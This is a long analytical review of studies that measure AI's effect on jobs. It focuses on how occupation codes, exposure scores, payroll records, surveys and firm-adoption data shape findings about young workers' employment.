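Companies such as Lightcast sell their data and usually keep their methods secret, so outsiders can't easily check the results. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) offer a more open alternative in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, which uses more than 155 million advertisements from 2015 to 2025. The advertisements come from the National Labor Exchange (NLx), a nonprofit partnership between an employers' association and state workforce agencies. The software is public, and the researchers have promised to release monthly totals by occupation, industry and state when the paper is published.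 Access to the advertisements themselves must be requested through the NLx Research Hub.

One program picks out the sentences that describe tasks, and another matches each sentence to the most similar O*NET task statement, keeping only very close matches. The team estimates that 85% of the matches kept are correct, but that the method finds only 56% of the tasks. Because every task must match an O*NET statement, the method either misses new kinds of work or counts them as older tasks. Wang, Wei and Wang avoid this problem by taking tasks directly from the text of the advertisements.

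The advantage of the public data is its size and frequency. O*NET has an average of 71 observations per occupation, all from a single point in time. The advertisements can show changes from month to month. In advertisements for software developers, for example, "Assign duties or responsibilities to project personnel" was not one of the ten most common tasks in 2015, but by 2025 made up 43.8% of the mentions of the top ten. A change this large may reflect new wording in advertisements as well as new work.

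The results for firefighters show how advertisements differ from a survey of workers. In O*NET, their second most important task is putting on protective clothing and breathing apparatus, but this is not among the 15 most common tasks in nearly 27,000 advertisements. Employers have little reason to mention it. Interviewing and hiring applicants is among the 15, probably because many advertisements describe the applicant's own interview.

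### When the text changes but the work doesn't

Advertisements describe what employers want from new staff, not what people do once they have the job. Atalay and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating the tasks of all existing jobs from past advertisements, and still found more than four fifths of the change within job titles. For AI the gap may be larger. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026), only 2.3% of advertisements expect applicants to use AI tools, although 45% of workers in the survey by Bick and colleagues use generative AI for their jobs. (Other researchers use such mentions to identify firms that adopt AI.)

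Chatbots now help write the advertisements too. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that about 3% of the text in LinkedIn job advertisements was AI-modified after ChatGPT's release. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports nearly 10% for engineering and sales jobs. The share has probably grown since. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that advertisements became easier to read after November 2022, which they think may be a sign of AI editing.

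This matters because the measured fall in exposure is small. Suppose an advertisement lists four equally weighted tasks, two of them exposed, for a score of 0.5. If a chatbot adds a line about building relationships with colleagues and the rater marks it as unexposed, the score falls to 0.4. If this happened to 10% of advertisements, the average would fall by 0.01, or two thirds of the measured fall, even though the work had not changed. If the chatbot instead added a line about an exposed task, such as preparing reports, the average would rise.

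*Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (2024) examines "ghost jobs", jobs that employers advertise but are not trying to fill. Some employers post them constantly because specialists take a long time to recruit. If ghost jobs are more common in occupations exposed to AI, such as software, advertisements overstate hiring there, and a firm that stops posting them appears to have cut its demand for workers. A single advertisement can also cover several vacancies.

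Employers also fill many jobs without advertising online, for example through acquaintances. Dodini and Smith note that Lightcast's data underrepresent farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services. These jobs tend to have low exposure. If a cleaning company that used to hire by word of mouth starts to advertise online, average exposure falls and the formula counts the change as reallocation, although no employer's hiring has changed.

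### The codes are still there

Wang, Wei and Wang's measure of the overall fall is an average of millions of individual scores, so it doesn't depend on occupation codes. Their split between reallocation and redesign does, because it compares groups defined partly by O*NET codes. According to Meisenbacher and colleagues, earlier independent checks of Lightcast's data, under the company's former name, found the occupation field less than 80% accurate.

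Even with correct codes, the formula can put a change in the wrong category. Suppose a firm automates its bookkeeping and gives the bookkeeper's remaining duties, mostly calls to clients, a new title that falls under customer service. The firm has redesigned one job, but the formula counts one fewer advertisement for a bookkeeper and one more for a customer service representative, so it records reallocation. The formula can also record reallocation within a code as redesign. If banks advertise for fewer software developers to write reports and more to maintain old payment systems, the code, industry and seniority stay the same, so the formula records redesign even though no employer has rewritten a job.

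## Employment and payroll records sorted by occupation

Payroll records and official surveys show who has a job, while job advertisements show whom employers want to hire. Most claims that people have already lost jobs to AI rest on payroll and survey data, which usually don't record whether AI does part of someone's work. Economists therefore compare employment across occupation codes with different AI exposure scores, so their results depend on who assigned the codes and how.

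### Young workers in ADP's records

ADP runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used a sample of its records covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They kept only firms that appear in every month, so that clients joining or leaving ADP would not look like hiring or layoffs. They ranked occupations by their Eloundou scores, counting tasks that need extra software at half weight, and divided them into five groups.

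Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (89/110 ≈ 0.81).

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Employment rose by 6% across the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed group, so the records show no general loss of jobs to AI. Firms mostly hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, and young workers left those occupations at a lower rate. Base pay changed little.

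The 19% is not directly comparable with the 16% decline reported in an earlier version with the same title (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which came from a regression that controlled for shocks to individual firms. By the simpler measure used now, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. The paper presents the gap as a description of the labor market, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

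### From job title to exposure group

Linking an employer's job title to an exposure score takes several steps. ADP first matches the title to one of more than 7,000 standardized titles. Its research team then assigns each standardized title a 2010 SOC code, using the job description, industry and location along with the title. The exposure scores use 2018 codes, so the economists convert the scores to 2010 codes with a crosswalk from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

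The 2010 codes poorly fit some of the jobs that matter most. There is none for data scientists, so ADP has to put data scientists under an older occupation, and they receive that occupation's score. Because ADP assigns codes to job titles rather than to individual workers, a wrong code affects everyone with that title. These errors do not average out the way a survey clerk's scattered mistakes might.

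Firms could also make employment in exposed jobs appear to fall by giving those jobs new titles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked how often workers moved between exposure groups and found no meaningful change over the period. This is reassuring about existing staff, but the check would miss a firm that used to hire junior analysts and now hires people for the same work under a title with a different code, because the new employees never move between groups.

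About 30% of the sample has no job title at all. The economists fill the gap with the worker's most recent known occupation or, if there is none, with the next one recorded. They drop anyone who still has no code. The choice of rule changes the size of the decline among young workers in the most exposed group:

| Treatment of missing codes | Employment in June 2026 (November 2022 = 1) |
|---|---|
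| Drop the worker | 0.92 |
| Copy the most recent earlier code | 0.93 |
| Copy an earlier code or, failing that, a later one (main method) | 0.88 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the rule of copying later occupation codes back to earlier months does not drive their findings. They are right about the direction, but a 12% decline is 50% larger than an 8% one, and the main method is biased toward larger declines. The data end in June 2026, so workers in that month have no later code to copy, while workers in November 2022 do. Copying codes backward therefore adds people to the starting count but not to the final one. Increasing the starting count by roughly 6% is enough to move the result from 0.93 to 0.88.

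The same bias lowers the figures for less exposed workers, so much of it may cancel out of the 19% gap. It would cancel fully only if titles were missing equally often in both groups. How often titles are missing varies little by age but more by industry, and exposure varies by industry too.

The 2026 version also uses a better crosswalk than the 2025 one. The simple comparison of employment trends stayed much the same, but the estimates comparing exposure groups within the same firm and month were more sensitive to the switch. The table shows the estimated change for 22- to 25-year-olds relative to the least exposed group, in log points, which are close to percentages.

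| Version | Second most exposed group | Most exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | −10.5 | −11.7 |
| August 2026, same rules for including firms | −12.8 | −5.3 |
| August 2026, looser rules for including firms | −11.3 | −6.8 |

With the rules unchanged, the estimate for the most exposed group fell by more than half and is no longer statistically significant. The new coding is a more likely cause than the extra data, which cover almost another year. The overall gap was widening, so a longer period should have made the estimate larger. The new coding may have moved some large occupations across the line between the top two groups. That would not change the 19% figure, which combines both groups. The 19% figure depends on the line between the third and fourth groups, and the third includes some very large occupations, such as registered nurses and retail salespeople.

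### Other scores and other explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other exposure scores: three versions of the Felten index, the score from Microsoft's Copilot logs, and a 2018 score of how suitable each occupation's work is for machine learning. With each score, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 10% to 13%.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In the worker survey by Bick and colleagues, the 2018 score explained under 1% of the variation in AI use across occupations. If a score that hardly predicts who uses AI yields the same decline as the others, the decline may follow something that all the scores share, such as a high rating for office work. The pattern across the five groups allows the same reading. Relative to the least exposed group, employment of young workers changed by +4, −1, −15 and −18 percentage points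 from the second group to the fifth. That looks more like a step between two kinds of occupation than a steady slope. (A step is also what a threshold effect of AI would produce.)

The economists entered three measures from Claude's logs into one regression: how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks, how often Claude does those tasks largely by itself, and how often people work on them with Claude. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, only the measure of Claude working largely by itself was linked to falling employment, with a drop of about 10% for each standard deviation increase. The link weakened steadily with age and was close to zero for people over 50. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern, although the measures have the same labelling problems as the logs.

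The next table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed groups changes when the economists control for other features of the occupations. It covers firms that ADP observed from 2018.

| Control | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
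| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for education halves the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two possible reasons. The pandemic may have harmed recent graduates' skills, in which case the smaller estimate is better because it excludes that harm. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes some of AI's effect. They treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

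The data only partly settle this. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the most exposed still shrank while the least exposed grew, so harm to graduates' skills is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Among occupations where more than 70% have a degree, employment fell overall and exposure made less difference. But these occupations can't be compared with similarly educated ones in the least exposed group, where no occupation has more than 35% college graduates. The education control is also a 2017 average for the occupation code, not the education of the person on the payroll. Calling the two figures a range may be too generous as well, since the lower one has a margin of error of about 10 points.

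From 2018–2019 to mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, because office work held up better during the pandemic. Their relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 or so undid the earlier gain by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterward. A study that started in 2020 would therefore measure a fall nearly twice as large as the one since November 2022.

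Researchers disagree about whether remote work explains much of the apparent link between AI exposure and junior hiring. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that it does. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on ADP's records, the link with AI remained and the link with remote work largely disappeared. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and identified junior workers by a seniority code that Revelio Labs assigns, while the replication used age. The results may differ partly because of these different definitions of junior workers.

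### What official surveys can show

Official data would be a natural check, but no single source combines detailed occupations, ages and recent figures.

| Source | Who reports the occupation | Strength | Main limit for studying AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | Households | Monthly, includes age | Very few people per occupation and age group |
| American Community Survey | Households | Much larger, includes age | Annual and slow to appear |
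| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Employers | Detailed occupations, about 1.1 million workplaces | Pools three years, omits freelancers |
| Unemployment insurance claims | State programs | Monthly, by state | Only 22 occupation groups |

The Current Population Survey interviews about 60,000 households a month. In the years that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, it included between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month. With about 35 people in a group, chance typically moves the count by around 17% (one divided by the square root of 35), so a 19% change in one occupation would be hard to tell from noise. Researchers can pool occupations and months, but then they can no longer see which jobs are shrinking.

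The American Community Survey is large enough to compare with ADP's payroll records. Between 2022 and 2024, the survey shows employment of young workers in the most exposed group falling by 2.2 points relative to the least exposed, with a confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1. ADP's records show a fall of 13.2 points over the same period. Miscoded occupations would shrink the gap in the survey, but they can't plausibly explain a difference this large. With two groups of equal size, about 42% of workers would have to be in the wrong group for a 13.2-point fall to appear as 2.2, and economists' estimates of the error rate are nearer 10%.

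Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing 25 points faster than unexposed ones and ADP shows them growing 7 points slower. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly match, with exposed jobs growing 21 points slower in the survey and 23 points slower in ADP's records. Some of the disagreement is an artifact of the survey, because the Census Bureau changed its population estimates for 2024 and advises against comparing totals across years. Counting respondents without weights raises the survey's overall gap to 4.7 points, still well under half of ADP's.

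ADP's sample also has a larger share of big firms and of workers in exposed occupations than the economy does, and firms that close drop out of it. If young people now find exposed jobs in small new firms, ADP's data would show a loss that did not occur in the economy as a whole. The 19% is therefore better evidence about hiring at established, mostly larger employers than about young workers in general.

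### Pooled years and a changed list

The most detailed official figures come from Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey. The economist Gad Levanon used it to compare job growth in 2015–2019 with growth in 2023–2025, after removing the average growth of the industries that employ each occupation. Employment of customer service representatives went from growing 3.2% a year to shrinking 4.2%, while growth for operations managers rose from 4.7% to 5.5%.

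Levanon chose those periods to avoid the switch to the 2018 SOC, but he still could not compare most computing occupations across them because the revision had split and renumbered those occupations. The occupations where AI use is most common therefore lack a clean baseline. Within 2023–2025, employment of computer programmers fell, while employment of software developers grew by about 2% a year and that of data scientists by about 17%. He notes that part of the programmers' decline is a long-running change of label from "programmer" to "developer".

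Pooling three years of answers makes changes in employment show up late. If the survey simply averaged them, the 2025 figure would cover 2023 to 2025 and the 2023 figure 2021 to 2023, so growth between the two would mostly reflect the change from 2022 to 2024. An occupation that lost 9% of its workers in 2025 would appear to have lost only 3%. For this reason, Levanon regards his estimates as a lower bound. The Bureau cautions against using the series to compare years.

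Levanon found that, across 29 groups of white-collar occupations, job growth had a correlation of +0.28 with the Felten index and +0.05 with the Eloundou scores. A good predictor of job losses should correlate negatively with job growth, so he argues that studies that find no effect of AI may have used a bad measure. This is a fair warning against treating exposure as displacement. But 29 groups is a small sample, and leaving out manual occupations removes most of the jobs with low scores, which makes any correlation harder to find.

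His results also complicate the finding that experienced workers show no gap. He finds that the numbers of clerks and customer service representatives are falling while those of managers and professionals are rising, and ADP's most exposed groups combine all four. If experienced clerks are losing jobs while experienced managers gain them, the combined group can look stable. The employer survey can't be used to test this because it does not record age.

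### Unemployment claims and interest rates

Unemployment records suggest that conditions in AI-exposed occupations began to worsen before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet et al., 2026) measures unemployment risk by dividing the number of people claiming unemployment insurance in each occupation group by the number employed in it, for every state and month from January 2015 to October 2025. This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in exposed groups than in unexposed ones, but the difference began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. Risk in the exposed groups leveled off after ChatGPT's release.

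The states report claims for only 22 major occupation groups, so Frank and colleagues had to give each group one score. They took an unweighted average over the group's detailed occupations, so a tiny occupation counts as much as a huge one. The averages range from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computing. Programmers and data scientists are in the same group, and all clerical workers are in another, so opposite changes within a group can cancel out.

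Unemployment claims also exclude many of the people in the payroll study, because someone who has just left college and can't find a first job usually can't claim benefits. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, claims may hardly change, so the flat claims after 2022 are compatible with ADP's falling hiring rates.

Frank and colleagues recognize this gap and study graduates using 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, which carry detailed occupation codes. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the difference began months before ChatGPT's release. The coarse groups therefore do not fully explain the early timing. However, the profiles record job starts only through December 2024, before much of the widening in ADP's records.

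Interest rates are the leading alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. According to a review by Brookings, a research institute in Washington, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found that job postings in exposed occupations started to fall in 2022 and argued that rising rates fit the timing better than AI does. When Frank and colleagues allowed exposed groups in their regression to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's interest rate, exposure after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing further. Without that adjustment, it seemed to have a large effect.

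Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations exposed to AI are generally less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. That is why controlling for interest rates barely changed their estimate. They also point out that the gap kept widening for more than three years after ChatGPT's release, while rates stabilized and then fell.

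The timing argument is the stronger part of this reply. The sensitivity measure comes from changes in interest rates before 2020 and reflects mainly industries that produce goods, as the authors acknowledge. It may be a poor guide to how software firms and banks responded in 2022, in which case controlling for it removes little of the distortion from interest rates. However, it is also hard to separate the effects of interest rates and AI using a single national rate that rose just as AI spread. Higher rates probably explain much of the early weakness in exposed occupations, but they don't easily explain why it has continued for young workers.

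The Brookings review also cites a study of the Current Population Survey in which unemployment rose less for workers in more exposed occupations. This seems to contradict Frank and colleagues, but they measure proportional changes, and the study may measure changes in percentage points. For example, if unemployment rises from 1% to 1.5% in exposed occupations and from 3% to 3.6% in the others, the exposed occupations have the smaller rise in percentage points (0.5 against 0.6) but the larger proportional rise (50% against 20%).

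### How fast the mix of occupations is changing

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, examined whether the mix of occupations was changing unusually fast, without using exposure scores in their main comparison. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they describe the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release as broadly stable. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this difference began before AI was in wide use. The pace was similar to that in the years after computers reached offices in the 1980s and in the early years of the commercial internet.

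A common way to measure change in the mix of occupations is to add up the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment and divide by two. If three occupations go from 50%, 30% and 20% of jobs to 48%, 31% and 21%, the result is (2 + 1 + 1) / 2 = 2 points, meaning that 2% of jobs have moved. Any such measure depends on the occupation codes. If firms replace junior analysts with senior ones under the same code, the measure stays the same. If 1% of workers get new titles that belong under another code, it rises by a point even though nobody's work has changed.

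The occupational mix is also a poor measure for detecting job losses among beginners. In ADP's records, 22- to 25-year-olds are less than 10% of workers, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022, which is fewer than 6% of all workers. A 19% shortfall among them equals about 1% of total employment, spread over many occupations and three and a half years. The Budget Lab's finding is good evidence against mass displacement, but the mix could look just as stable if AI caused the entire shortfall.

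### Seniority within one occupation

Revelio Labs' data can be used to compare jobs at different levels of seniority within one occupation code. Revelio gives each job an SOC code, even in Europe, and uses a model to estimate its seniority. *Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, uses Revelio's records of jobs at large firms from January 2021 to October 2025, about 21 million in the United States and 9 million in the European Union. It measures how each occupation's share of a firm's jobs changed after October 2022, separately for six levels of seniority.

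The main example is customer service representatives, who all share one code and one exposure score. In both regions, employment fell at the two most junior levels. At the next level up, it grew significantly in Europe, while the American estimates showed no clear change. The occupation's total headcount would not show these differences.

The pattern extends beyond customer service. Across all occupations, employment at the lowest level fell by 8.1% in Europe and 8.6% in the United States, while the third level grew by 17.2% and 10.3%. Promotions may account for part of this. If firms promote their junior staff as usual but hire fewer replacements, the lowest level shrinks and the next ones grow, even without new demand for experienced people. Bagnoli and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate reduced hiring from exits or changes in promotion.

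Their comparisons by exposure need more caution. They excluded about 22% of SOC titles in the American data because those titles lacked the information needed to score them. In a trial with 30 large firms, they compared the Eloundou scores with a new score based on the tone of news coverage about each task, weighted by task shares. Employment at the second-lowest level differed between the least and most exposed groups by about 4 points with the Eloundou scores and about 10 with the new one. They chose the new score partly because it showed employment losses rising steadily with exposure, so it is unsurprising that losses also rise with exposure in the larger sample. The result for customer service representatives does not have this weakness, since that analysis does not use exposure scores.

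### Evidence without job codes

Researchers can use some federal records to track graduates' employment and earnings without a code for each person's job. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, sorts new graduates by how exposed their college major is to AI. For the most exposed graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Because students choose their majors before they are hired, changes in job titles can't affect who counts as exposed. By contrast, pay hardly changed in ADP's comparison, which covers people who got full-time jobs in a given occupation. That comparison can't measure the loss to a graduate who expected to be an analyst but works in a shop.

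Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite another Census Bureau paper, Tucker (2026), which sorts workers by age and industry and finds a similar pattern among the young. An industry code describes the employer, so it does not depend on the worker's job title. But sorting by industry counts an accounting firm's receptionist and its auditors as equally exposed.

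## Data on firms that adopt AI

Payroll studies such as the one based on ADP's records compare occupations, so their results depend on the exposure score assigned to each occupation. Economists can instead compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. For example, claims clerks at two insurers have the same occupation code and exposure score. If only one insurer uses AI, a difference in how many clerks the two employ can't come from the score.

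Economists usually call the method difference-in-differences. Suppose the insurer that adopts AI goes from 100 clerks to 104 in two years, and the other goes from 100 to 107. The estimated effect of AI is 4% − 7%, or −3 percentage points. This estimate is right only if the number of clerks would have grown at the same rate at both insurers without AI.

Exposure is a weak substitute for data on adoption. Lindenlaub and colleagues found that exposure alone explained 14% of the variation in AI adoption between occupations. An index that also included workers' productivity relative to their pay and the cost of using AI explained almost 60%. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the economists inferred the costs partly from who had adopted AI.

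### Exposure by firm, occupation and year

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measures each occupation's exposure to AI separately for each firm and year. It uses Revelio Labs' data on about 58 million LinkedIn profiles linked to listed companies, mainly from 2014 to 2023, to find employees who build AI applications for their own employer. A language model extracted more than a million descriptions of AI uses from about 500,000 of these jobs. For instance, one JPMorgan Chase employee worked on forecasting risk and fraud in the bank's lending businesses.

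The economists measured how close in meaning each description was to each O*NET task, and counted the closest 5% of pairs as related. A task's exposure in a firm is the share of the firm's AI applications related to it. At JPMorgan, AI for forecasting and fraud detection was closest to the tasks of accountants, auditors and other financial specialists. Walmart's AI for pricing and supply chains was closest to the tasks of purchasing managers and buyers. So an accountant at Walmart can have a different exposure from one at JPMorgan.

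Hampole and colleagues summarized each occupation in each firm with two statistics, calculated from each task's exposure x and weight w. The weights come from O*NET's importance ratings and add up to 1.

mean exposure = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

concentration = w₁(x₁ − mean)² + w₂(x₂ − mean)² + …

They multiplied both by log(1 + N), where N is the number of AI applications at the firm, so that exposure is higher in firms that use more AI.

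In their model, a higher mean usually lowers demand for an occupation because AI does more of its work. Concentration raises demand, because workers can move their time from the few tasks AI does well to the rest. Two invented jobs, each with four equally weighted tasks, have the same mean:

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of task 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Exposure of tasks 2, 3 and 4 | 0.3 each | 0.1 each |
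| Mean exposure | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Concentration | 0 | 0.12 |

Job A might be a customer service job in which a chatbot handles some of every kind of question. Job B might be an office job in which software files the expense reports and barely affects the other three tasks. An ordinary exposure score would be the same for both jobs.

Hampole and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure lowers an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, and that a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raises it by about 7.5%. If the 0.12 difference in the example were one standard deviation, job B's share would end up about 7.5% higher than job A's.

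The net effects are small, partly because the two statistics tend to rise together (their correlation is 0.67). Within firms, employment in the highly exposed occupations near the 90th percentile of pay fell by about 3.1% relative to the lowest-paid ones. Firms that used more AI also grew faster, which slightly more than made up for the loss. Food preparation jobs lost share of total employment even though their tasks have little exposure to AI, because their employers adopted little AI and grew more slowly, which a score based only on tasks can't capture.

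Because firms don't adopt AI at random, the economists predicted each firm's adoption from the number of AI graduates at the universities where it had traditionally recruited, a method called instrumental variables. If Boston University produces more AI graduates than Wharton, a bank that recruits in Boston can adopt AI more cheaply. The method fails if those universities also send the firm better recruits of other kinds. Comparing occupations within the same firm is safer, since anything that helps the whole firm equally cancels out.

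An earlier version by Hampole and colleagues, published in February 2025, used a different instrument, based on the other companies from which each firm hires. Its estimates were almost the same, 14% and 8%, which is reassuring. A supporting result was less stable, as the fall in demand for skills linked to a more exposed task shrank from 4.5% in that version to 2% in the September revision.

Job descriptions on LinkedIn also miss firms that buy AI from outside. This is a small problem for the older machine learning that dominates the data, because companies often built it themselves, but a large one for chatbots. An insurer that buys 5,000 chatbot subscriptions may have no employee whose job description mentions building AI.

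### The same two statistics since 1850

*Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) applies the two statistics to patents and American census occupations from 1850 onward. Huben Liu and three of the four economists behind the AI study wrote it. No official task lists exist for the early decades, so they had a language model with web search write about 14 tasks for each occupation in each decade.

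One standard deviation higher mean exposure predicted 11 to 13 points less employment growth over a decade, while one standard deviation higher concentration predicted 6 to 7 points more. The AI findings are more credible because such different data show relationships with the same signs. But the task lists may reflect hindsight, because a language model trained on accounts of how machines replaced the men who blew window glass may describe their work in terms close to the patent's. The lists resemble official ones for 1940, 1980 and 2010, but the economists had nothing to compare the older lists with.

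They also had no record of which firms adopted each invention, so exposure again varied only by occupation. The estimates for 1880 to 1920 were close to zero. One of several explanations they offer is that the census often gave a factory job a different code from the artisan job it replaced, so a weaver who moved from a workshop to a mill could appear to have left her occupation.

### Danish workplaces

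The best data on who uses chatbots come from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official employment records. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants and teachers, in late 2023 and late 2024. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the second survey. The linked records give each person's monthly pay, hours and occupation through December 2024.

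About 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, and only 6% banned them. Occupation explained 10.6% of the variation in encouragement. Within occupations, firms' age, size and other observable features explained just 1.3%. Similar firms therefore made different choices, which lets researchers compare adopters with similar firms that did not adopt.

Simply comparing the earnings of AI users and non-users would be misleading. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor had such an employer, and other users earned about 4% more, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT's release. Lee notes that workers, like firms, may adopt AI because they expect it to help them, for example in their evaluations or job security. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes instead of levels,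 they found effects on earnings and hours close to zero and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Daily users and people who reported saving more than an hour a day had no detectable gains in pay either.

Employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also changed no differently from employment elsewhere, to within 2%. Early-career employment fell in several of the 11 occupations, as it did in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged them. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out a drop of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of workers at those workplaces. Early-career workers make up about 8% of the total, so a drop of that size would be about 4% of early-career workers.

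From this they calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the overall fall of about 0.6 points in the early-career share. They call this a small fraction, but it is almost a quarter of the fall.

The 2% bound is also looser than it sounds, because 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where employers took no initiative, compared with 76% where employers only encouraged it. If AI's effect on jobs is proportional to the share of workers who use it, comparing the two groups captures only the difference of roughly 35 points, or a little under half of the effect. A true loss of about 4% at workplaces that encouraged use would then appear as 2%.

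*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares such bounds with the time AI saves. American workers report that generative AI saves them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their working hours, so employment would fall by only about that much even if firms turned every saved hour into job cuts. Two comparisons of American occupations found no clear job losses, but they can't rule out a fall that small. The Danish early-career result is more informative, because Meng and Chen calculate that it limits job losses to about a third of the time saved, assuming that only young workers lose jobs and that new chatbot users save as much time as existing ones.

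The records end in December 2024, so they don't cover the coding tools and agents that spread afterward. In ADP's records, the gap for young American workers kept widening for another year and a half.

Chatbots had already changed what people did at work. About 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks where employers took the initiative, compared with about 8% where employers didn't. Teachers reported checking homework for AI-written text, and lawyers reported drafting rules for using AI. Headcounts and pay records don't show these changes.

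### Junior staff at American adopters

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) used American résumés and job advertisements to compare junior and senior staff. It identified firms that had adopted AI by their advertisements for generative AI skills. According to Meng and Chen, the paper found slower hiring of junior workers within firms.

Comparing junior and senior workers in the same firm removes the effect of anything that changes both groups equally, such as a bad year for sales that shrinks every team by the same percentage. But a bad year usually hurts junior workers more, because firms stop hiring before they lay anyone off. If adopters had a worse 2023 than other firms, the comparison would show a loss of junior jobs even if AI had no effect.

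Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements reveal the use of general tools such as chatbots. Suppose 60 of 100 firms use AI but only five of those 60 advertise for AI skills. The other 95 firms then include 55 users. If AI lowers junior employment by 10% at every user, it falls by 10% at the five advertisers and by an average of 5.8% at the other firms, so the measured effect is only 4.2 percentage points. This error would understate an effect, so it can't explain why the American study found one and the Danish study didn't.

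Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, identified AI adopters by their spending. They linked payments made through Ramp, a business card and bill payment company, to Revelio's employment records for 21,559 American firms. Firms that spent heavily on AI grew by roughly 10% after adopting it, and their entry-level headcount rose by 12%. Firms that spent little saw no statistically significant change.

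Payments are much better evidence of AI adoption than advertisements, but firms that expect to grow may be more likely to invest in AI. Suppliers often charge for AI tools per user, so hiring can also raise a firm's AI spending. Ramp's customers may also differ from other employers. The positive result is therefore weak evidence that AI creates entry-level jobs, though it is hard to reconcile with the claim that heavy adopters in general are cutting them.

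Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't compare adopters with other firms because ADP's records don't name the firms. Instead, they grouped states by how much their residents use Claude. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least where use was lightest. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but states with heavy use probably also have more technology firms, which struggled after 2022 for other reasons.

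### How many firms use AI

Surveys of firms in the same months produced very different estimates of AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, based on special questions added to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia actively used AI. That survey put identical questions to almost 6,000 senior executives in those countries, also between November and January, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. The Atlanta Fed (2026), which ran the American part, puts the US figure at 78%.

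Part of the gap comes from how each survey counts firms. The Census figure rises from 18% to 32% when firms count in proportion to their number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the figure is between 50% and 60%.

The wording probably matters too. If a plumbing company's owner asks a chatbot to polish an estimate, she may say that her firm uses AI, but not that it uses AI in a business function such as sales or accounting. This is plausible because more than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Measuring the effect of wording alone would require putting both questions to similar firms at the same time.

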